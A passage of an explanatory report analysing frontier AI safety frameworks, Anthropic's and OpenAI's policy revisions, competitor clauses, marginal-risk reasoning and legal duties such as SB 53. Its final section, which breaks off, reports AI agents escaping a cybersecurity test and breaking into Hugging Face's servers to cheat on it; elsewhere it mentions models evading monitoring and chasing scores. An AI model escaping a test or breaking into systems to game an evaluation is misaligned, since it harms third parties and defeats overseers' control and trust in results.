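| Element | What the company undertakes to do | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
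| Deployment safeguards | Prevent misuse of released models | 12 |
| Accountability | Have people inside or outside the company oversee the framework | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework over time | 12 |
| Security of model weights | Prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Define the abilities that require stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Stop a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
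| Timing of evaluations | Test models at set points | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test models in ways that do not underestimate them | 7 |

Only six companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had neither.

These counts measure how common an element is but not how demanding it is. For example, Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The comparison is also out of date in places. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1. Google DeepMind has also replaced the version METR used. Its April 2026 revision added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover some harms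 that are significant but not severe.

### A duty not to harm, made specific

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind presents its thresholds as applications of moral principles, so any account of the ethics behind them is an interpretation. The most natural interpretation is that a threshold rule specifies a duty not to harm. For example, OpenAI's rule for biology is roughly that the company must not release a model that could help a novice create a known biological threat until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. The rule specifies whom it binds, what they must not do and when, and these details are clearly relevant to avoiding harm.

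The rule does less well on Richardson's narrowing test, which requires every act that complies with the specified norm to comply with the original one too. OpenAI could follow its rule by adding all the required safeguards before releasing a model, and an attacker could still get past them and use the model to kill people. The original norm must therefore be weaker than "do no harm", such as "do not expose people to an excessive risk of severe harm". This weaker norm is also more realistic, because a developer that had to guarantee that nobody would come to harm could not release anything.

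In most of these scenarios, a terrorist or criminal would do the harm directly, using a capability the developer provided without asking who wanted it. The frameworks hold the company responsible for supplying the means, which is reasonable when it can foresee the misuse.

The frameworks treat failing to help very differently from causing harm. In the release case, about 10,000 patients would die if the developer withheld the model. OpenAI would count an attack that killed that many people as severe harm, but no capability threshold applies to deaths that a model could have prevented. A utilitarian would object to this asymmetry, though it fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help.

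### The other three principles

The table gives the wording from each of four frameworks that comes closest to each of the four principles. The NVIDIA and Cohere entries come from METR's list of the threats each framework covers, so a dash in those columns does not mean that the full framework lacks the principle.

| Principle | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | NVIDIA | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm" | "severe risks are adequately mitigated" | "Cyber Offense" | "malware, child sexual exploitation" |
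| Beneficence | "unlocking discoveries and cures" | "balancing safety with innovation" | – | – |
| Autonomy or consent | "society can make well-informed choices" | "change beliefs and behavior" | "Persuasion and Manipulation" | – |
| Justice | "benefits all of humanity" | Absent from its risk levels and decision rules | "Unlawful discrimination at-scale" | "illegal discriminatory outcome" |

Beneficence appears mainly as a reason for building AI. OpenAI mentions cures when it introduces biology as an area of risk, but the number of diseases a model could cure does not affect whether it reaches the High threshold. Some frameworks have clauses that let benefits outweigh risks, and these affect decisions more than general remarks about cures or innovation. OpenAI also accepts some positive duties that go beyond its own products. It is to contribute to better cyberdefence policies and tools once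 a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, and to better public policy and pandemic preparedness once one reaches the Critical level in biology.

Several frameworks use the word "autonomy", but usually to mean a model's ability to act without human direction. Respect for people's autonomy appears mostly in the frameworks' treatment of manipulation, which can bypass a person's judgement. Even there, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on severe harm. If a model persuaded a few thousand lonely people to hand over their savings, that would show little respect for their autonomy but might cause too little damage to meet the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no manipulation threshold, although the separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published to meet legal requirements covers manipulation.

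Consent is harder to find in these frameworks. OpenAI wants to share what it learns so that society can make well-informed choices about managing new risks. This resembles informed consent, but members of the public who read OpenAI's assessment of Astra can't refuse their share of the risk the way a patient can refuse treatment.

NVIDIA and Cohere go furthest on justice. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. But the discrimination METR lists is already illegal, and a ban on it would not help a small laboratory that has no legal right to use a restricted model. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity is broader, but it is an aim with no rule about who should get access first.

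OpenAI's five criteria also make it difficult for an injustice to qualify as a tracked risk. Suppose a biased hiring system unfairly costs 10 million people $20,000 each. The total of $200 billion is large enough to count as severe harm. But the harm may not be net new, because employers could already discriminate with older software, and it may not be irremediable, because courts could order compensation. OpenAI could therefore leave this risk out of its tracked categories without deciding that fairness matters less than safety.

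### Checklist, specified principles or hidden theory?

Some of the frameworks' text supports calling them checklists in the critics' sense. Google DeepMind's framework lists factors that staff could consider when they assess the risk that remains after safeguards. For misuse, these include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models can do. The framework doesn't assign weights to these factors, so if the safeguards are strong but attempts at misuse are frequent, staff have to decide for themselves which matters more.

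Other parts of the frameworks are much more definite. OpenAI lists five criteria and specifies that an ability must meet all of them to be tracked. The thresholds are also quite specific. Google DeepMind's highest threshold for AI research is a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" trying to make the company's AI more capable. That leaves some room for argument, but far less than "be careful with powerful models" would. These parts look like principles that someone has specified.

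The frameworks' wording is weak evidence for any one moral theory, because each framework is a procedure that people could accept for different reasons. Much of it would suit a utilitarian. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by "expected harm" and requires safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk. OpenAI asks how much a model helps an attacker compared with the tools of 2021, and sets its bar for severe harm by the number of victims or the amount of money lost, whoever the victims are. But OpenAI's rule about halting at the Critical level does not depend on how much good further development would do. A utilitarian might defend that rule because companies tend to underestimate disasters, while a Kantian might defend it because the potential victims never agreed to the risk.

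The second reading fits best, but only up to the point where a model crosses a threshold. The companies specify in detail when a model becomes dangerous, but they describe how much danger may remain with words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". Two OpenAI managers could agree that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it refused 91.5% of the test requests, and still disagree about whether to release it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, welcomes the new capability levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement. When a company decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable, it is balancing in Beauchamp and Childress's sense, but without the six conditions they set for doing so.

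### Must a plan for catastrophes be a complete ethics?

Companies can fairly answer the complaint that their frameworks leave out justice and consent by saying that other rules can cover them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares planning for AI emergencies to writing fire-resistant building codes. A building code doesn't need to set fair wages for builders, because other rules do that. Chinese regulation already has a similar division. Providers of public chatbots and similar services must show that their models avoid discrimination and respect individual rights, while requirements aimed at catastrophic risks are much less developed.

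Google DeepMind says its framework complements other Google practices, which address other risks in line with the company's AI Principles. OpenAI likewise says that it addresses many harms that fall below its threshold for severe harm. It also has a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. At least two of these resemble principles from medicine.

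This reply works for everyday bias in a chatbot's answers, but less well for the catastrophic risks themselves. A building code can ignore builders' wages, but it should consider tenants who cannot use the stairs. Similarly, a release might expose everyone to a small risk of a pandemic while most of the benefits go to patients in rich countries, and people in countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most in an attack. A threshold based only on total harm does not account for these differences, even though they are part of the severe risk that the framework exists to manage.

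The Model Spec can't fill this gap, because a model could show all five values in every conversation while OpenAI unfairly excluded small laboratories from using it. Google's AI Principles do apply to the company's own decisions, but their general test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks doesn't settle how either should be distributed.

### Two research communities

The gap may partly reflect the field's history. Lists of AI principles came largely from AI ethics, whose researchers focus on fairness, accountability and the harms of existing systems. Frontier safety frameworks came from AI safety, whose researchers focus on controlling very capable systems and preventing catastrophes.

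Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

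The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably overstates it. The network included only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. Keywords also only roughly indicate a paper's topic. The study covered academic papers, not the people who write company frameworks, so it makes a shared history a plausible but unproven explanation for what the frameworks omit.

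Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that divide the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Some people in AI ethics think attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from injustices already happening. Some people in AI safety think calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked ability be measurable resembles the second argument. Testers can count how many software flaws a model exploits, but no standard test shows whether a vetting scheme is fair. Still, a developer could at least count how many laboratories in poor countries applied for access and how many of them it turned away.

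## How do the frameworks weigh benefits and competition against risk?

A capability threshold depends on how much harm a model could do. But a model that reaches one could also do a lot of good, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Anthropic has changed its position on how much weight to give these benefits and this competition, and its successive policies make it the clearest case to study.

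### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The promise implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready, however useful the model might be.

Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For example, once AI can do the work of large research teams, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that even a malicious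 employee with full access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic wants every developer to meet this standard but will not commit to meeting it alone.

The latest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to the world at large to outweigh their downsides. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

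| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do safeguards keep the risk acceptable? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? |
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Explain any decision to proceed, and delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic may cite marginal risk, with extra approval |

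Anthropic may soon revise the policy again. The company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### From a limit to a comparison

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a billion people, and its model carries a 1 in 50,000 chance. Under a fixed limit, the developer must withhold the model whether it would save 10,000 patients or 100,000. If the developer instead compares benefits with risks, it weighs the lives saved against an expected 20,000 deaths, so it would release the model if it saved 100,000 patients but not if it saved 10,000.

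The limit protects the people who might die in an attack, and that protection does not weaken when others stand to gain more. The comparison is closer to utilitarianism, although Anthropic has not adopted a moral theory and does not say how many lives would have to be saved to justify a given risk.

The change also affects what an employee can object to. Under version 2.2, she could argue that the safeguards did not meet the required standard. Under version 3.4, she can argue that the benefits do not justify the risk, but Anthropic can satisfy this part of the policy by explaining why it disagrees.

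The old limit always had exceptions. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

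Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed a competitor's conduct to excuse Anthropic from its own standards, but only in a footnote, and only if the competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 moved the idea to the centre of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected a competitor to meet that condition, and acknowledged that none had yet done so.

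### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had long promoted policies of this kind, defended the new version. He thought that a pause by one company might do more harm than good, and that the old rules were too rigid for risks that were poorly understood when the rules were written. He also worried that requirements the company could not realistically meet would put staff under pressure to conclude that a model was less dangerous, or a safeguard better, than it was. This last concern is reasonable, but the new policy creates a similar temptation, because staff who want to release a model can now overstate its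 benefits as well as understate its risks.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, saw advantages in fuller public reporting on risk but was concerned about the weaker commitments. It also noted that the old policy had an escape clause, so the new one is less of a change than some critics suggest.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the new policy in a list of complaints about the company because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model and filtering biological information very strictly. Mowshowitz agrees that these were large sacrifices. But making sacrifices voluntarily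 doesn't answer Calvin's complaint, which was that Anthropic no longer binds itself to make them.

Anthropic always described the policy as a document it would revise, so it can fairly say that nobody received an unconditional promise. Still, employees may have joined the company, and officials may have held back from regulating it, partly because of its stated commitments. On Ross's view of promises, Anthropic must show that the new policy will probably have much better results, not just somewhat better ones, and it should try to make up for what those people lost. Publishing detailed risk reports does a little of this, because outsiders who can no longer rely on a limit can learn how the company reasons.

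### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic retained some commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
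| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

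This list omits the most likely situation, in which several developers have highly capable models and one of them cannot show that its model is safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Its commitment to match careful competitors therefore no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

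The appendix also lets Anthropic go ahead when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence about its lead or strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and developers keep much of this information secret. The opposite rule would require Anthropic to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was being careless. Anthropic might often delay unnecessarily under that rule, but the public would not bear the risk of Anthropic's ignorance.

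These details may already matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that does, whether it must delay depends on whether a competitor will soon have one too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. People could reasonably disagree about whether March 2028 counts as "soon".

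### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

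These conditions are stricter than version 2.2's footnote, especially the requirement that OpenAI remain safer than the competitor. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be safer. The condition about overall risk is then the only real protection, and it depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase.

When Google DeepMind's staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, they may consider what other companies' models can do. The February 2025 version of the company's framework also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one developer adopted them. Securing one model against theft, for example, achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from another company.

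Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. If a competitor's model already made the plan possible, Meta's model would not meet the first condition. The rule is therefore stricter for the first developer to reach a dangerous ability than for those that follow. Meta also weighed the expected benefits of a release against its remaining risks.

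The four companies differ in how openly they treat benefits. Meta and Anthropic make benefits part of the decision. OpenAI's thresholds don't include them, but its managers could still consider benefits when deciding whether safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that outsiders can examine the reasoning if the company publishes enough of it.

### "If we stop, someone worse will proceed"

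All these clauses rest partly on an old argument, which the British philosopher Bernard Williams examined in 1973 with an example that fits AI developers well. George, an out-of-work chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster.

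A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that George cannot treat his deepest commitments as just one more item to add to the total.

Jonathan Glover replied in 1975 that someone who refuses only so that his own hands stay clean may care too much about his own virtue, if other people suffer as a result. But he also thought that people too readily accept the argument that someone else will do the work anyway, because they forget the side effects of their choice. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may make the work seem respectable. On Glover's view, George should find out whether his choice really makes no difference before he uses that as an excuse.

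Williams's point about integrity applies more easily to an engineer deciding whether to work for an AI company than to the company itself. The public has little reason to care whether Anthropic stays true to its deepest commitments if doing so makes a catastrophe more likely. His point about responsibility applies better to the company. If terrorists use Anthropic's model to kill people, the fact that they could have used another company's model would be a poor defence.

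Glover's question is harder for AI developers than it was for George, because the side effects are large and people disagree about whether they help or harm. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the front leads others to be more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a company could set good standards from second place.

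The assumption that others will carry on regardless is also doubtful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models, published ideas and proven efficiency gains, so if the leaders slowed down, their followers would probably slow down too, though not by as much. These estimates are rough and don't cover how American companies would respond to one another. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, which suggests that they might not carry on regardless, although it is much easier to support a slowdown than to carry one out.

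The claim that a competitor would be worse is also open to question. George has good evidence about the other chemist, but AI companies are judging their own competitors, and each has a commercial reason to think it is the most careful. At most one can be, so most companies that use the argument on these grounds must be wrong.

### Two developers and a missing risk

Glover also described 100 bandits who each take a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but together they leave the villagers hungry. Developers who rely on marginal risk can make a similar mistake, even when each addition to the risk is large enough to measure.

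Suppose there are two equally careful developers, A and B, and the total risk of catastrophe depends on what they both do.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1% | 4% |
| **A proceeds** | 4% | 5% |

If B is going to proceed anyway, A raises the risk by only one percentage point, from 4% to 5%. The same is true of B if A is going to proceed. Each developer truthfully reports a marginal risk of one point, but together they raise the risk by four points, from 1% to 5%, which is two more than the sum of their reports.

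They are left out because each developer treats the risk from the other as a given. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Developer A may be unable to avoid the risk from developer B, but B could avoid it by pausing.

One way to account for the whole increase is to average what a developer adds if it goes first with what it adds if it goes second. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Going first adds three points and going second adds one, so each developer is responsible for two points, and the shares add up to four. The average is a fairer way to assign responsibility, but it does not settle what A should do. If A cannot influence B, its choice still makes a difference of only one point.

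The developers could reach a bad result even if both cared only about the public. Suppose they agree that the benefits of each model would justify 1.5 points of risk. If A expects B to proceed, A should proceed too, because its model would add only one point of risk. If A expects B to pause, A should pause, because going ahead alone would add three points. The same reasoning applies to B, so they could both pause or both proceed, depending on what each expects from the other. Both pausing is better, because proceeding together would add four points of risk for benefits that justify only three.

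Benefits can overlap just as risks can. If both models would discover mostly the same treatments, the second might add only half a point of benefit. A should then pause even if B proceeds. A company that discounts its risks because competitors would create them anyway should also discount benefits that competitors would provide anyway. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it requires a benefits analysis that includes any benefits of advancing the frontier, but it does not explicitly require this discount.

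Anthropic's case for staying in the race sometimes goes beyond the claim that it adds little risk. Anthropic also suggests that the total risk could be higher if careful developers paused, because they would lose their influence on safety research and policy. In the example, the risk if B proceeded alone would then be, say, 6% instead of 4%, and A would reduce the risk by taking part. This could be true, but it needs different evidence. A developer can show that its marginal risk is small by comparing its model with competitors' models, but to show that its presence makes everyone safer, it has to estimate how its competitors would have behaved without it.

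Even at 6%, both developers would do better to pause together, which would lower the risk to 1%. The argument that someone worse will proceed is therefore at best a reason for one company not to stop alone.

### Limits for everyone at once

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI cited its September pause as a reason for common standards, because it had lost ground to competitors without knowing whether they were being equally careful.

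Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Under this commitment, no amount of benefit would justify surrendering that control. It will constrain developers only if they can agree on what counts as surrendering control.

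OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, alongside other tests. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's figures. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to perplexity as the basis for a limit.

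His main objection is that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage where it learns to solve problems and write code. The table gives figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply. Loss is another way to express perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction. The capability index combines results from many tests.

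| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure and that a limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

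These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but an imperfect limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with published weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of models with published weights. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

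Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including testing finished models, checking directly whether models can evade monitoring, and placing outside auditors inside companies. He also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has cautiously started to do this alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

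Resident auditors would help with the problem in the two-developer example by letting each developer learn whether the other was really pausing. They could also supply the strong evidence about competitors that Anthropic needs before its promises to match them take effect. But a developer outside the agreement could still proceed, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

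## Do the frameworks constrain what developers do?

OpenAI's proposed limits would need someone to enforce them, as do companies' existing frameworks. A framework constrains a company only if it stops the company from doing something it would otherwise have done. Outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without its framework, so most of the evidence comes from the frameworks' text. Researchers have examined whether the wording rules anything out and whether companies change it without saying so.

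### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, marking down phrases like "we may consider", and averaged the results across four equally weighted areas. For Anthropic, they used version 2.2 of its framework, which contained the promise to pause that the company later dropped.

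| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible criteria cannot fully explain the low scores. The ranking is less meaningful because it depends on how the areas are weighted. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.1%. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation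 it had promised.

The frameworks scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and none scored above 10%. Measures against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts.

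Ten of the companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks are therefore fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about what would make the decision wrong.

### What OpenAI's wording allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied a single framework more closely. They sorted its provisions by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action, a method borrowed from research on what objects such as doors and apps let people do. They define a demand as something nobody can work around.

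Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's framework. Of the 24 types of AI risk on a standard list, the framework requests some evaluation of three and some research into three more. It only allows OpenAI to evaluate the other 18, which include discrimination and loss of privacy. The chief executive can reject the recommendations of OpenAI's internal safety advisers or decide without them. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but they class this oversight as a request because nothing in the framework forces the board to act.

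Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's framework guarantees no mitigation, but this follows almost automatically from their definition of a demand. They point out that the framework is only a PDF file. A hospital's consent policy is also only a document, yet it binds surgeons because regulators, courts and colleagues would act if surgeons ignored it. Coggins and colleagues also infer from OpenAI's removal of the "medium" level that the company encourages the release of models with dangerous abilities at that level. This is a stretch, since OpenAI said it removed the level because it had played no part in its decisions. The analysis is more useful for showing who has discretion. One person can overrule the safety advisers, and within the company only the board can overrule that person.

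### Changes that companies do not announce

Even a strict rule offers little protection if the company can quietly replace it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined 710 commitments in twelve framework revisions by seven companies, comparing the changes between versions with what each company had said about them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company.

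For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of its changes. Of the 392 material changes in these revisions, the companies' accounts did not mention 118 (30%). For another 134, they named the general type of commitment but did not make clear how it had changed. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines both groups. In one case, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold for AI that accelerates research "e.g. 2x" with one that gave no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

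When companies altered an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text 75% of the time. They failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. But if the 173 new commitments left out of the 75% figure are included, about 250 changes strengthened a framework and 230 weakened one. This tally is also crude, because it counts a minor new promise as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

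The figures are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disagreements. The models' codes differed most on whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it.

Zhu would require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already partly does this by publishing marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it had loosened its commitments but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes.

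### What the law adds

Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but some now have legal duties to write and follow them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, applies from January 2027. In the European Union, a developer can sign a Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act.

| Rule | What a developer must produce | Must it follow its own framework? | Who sets the thresholds? |
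|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public framework covering listed topics, and a public justification within 30 days of a material change | Yes | The developer |
| RAISE Act | A public framework similar to California's, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes | The developer |
| EU Code | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with a changelog for each update | Yes, if it has signed | The developer, within some requirements |

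Of the three rules, the European code specifies the most about what a framework must contain. According to METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. But none of the three sets a maximum acceptable risk. SB 53 is narrower than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that drafts of the new law would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but legislators removed that power.

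Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The state can penalise a developer that commits to a refusal rate of 99% and achieves 98%, but it would find it much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "robust" safeguards. SB 53 has not made companies noticeably more open about revising their frameworks. On Zhu's stricter measure, the share of changes that companies failed to announce clearly was 60% before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

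A dispute in February 2026 showed that what a framework requires of a developer can depend on its wording. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had also broken SB 53.

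OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to assess that kind of autonomy. A company that writes an unclear rule and then interprets it in its own favour is not much constrained by it, even if its interpretation is sincere.

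### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit that California later filed.

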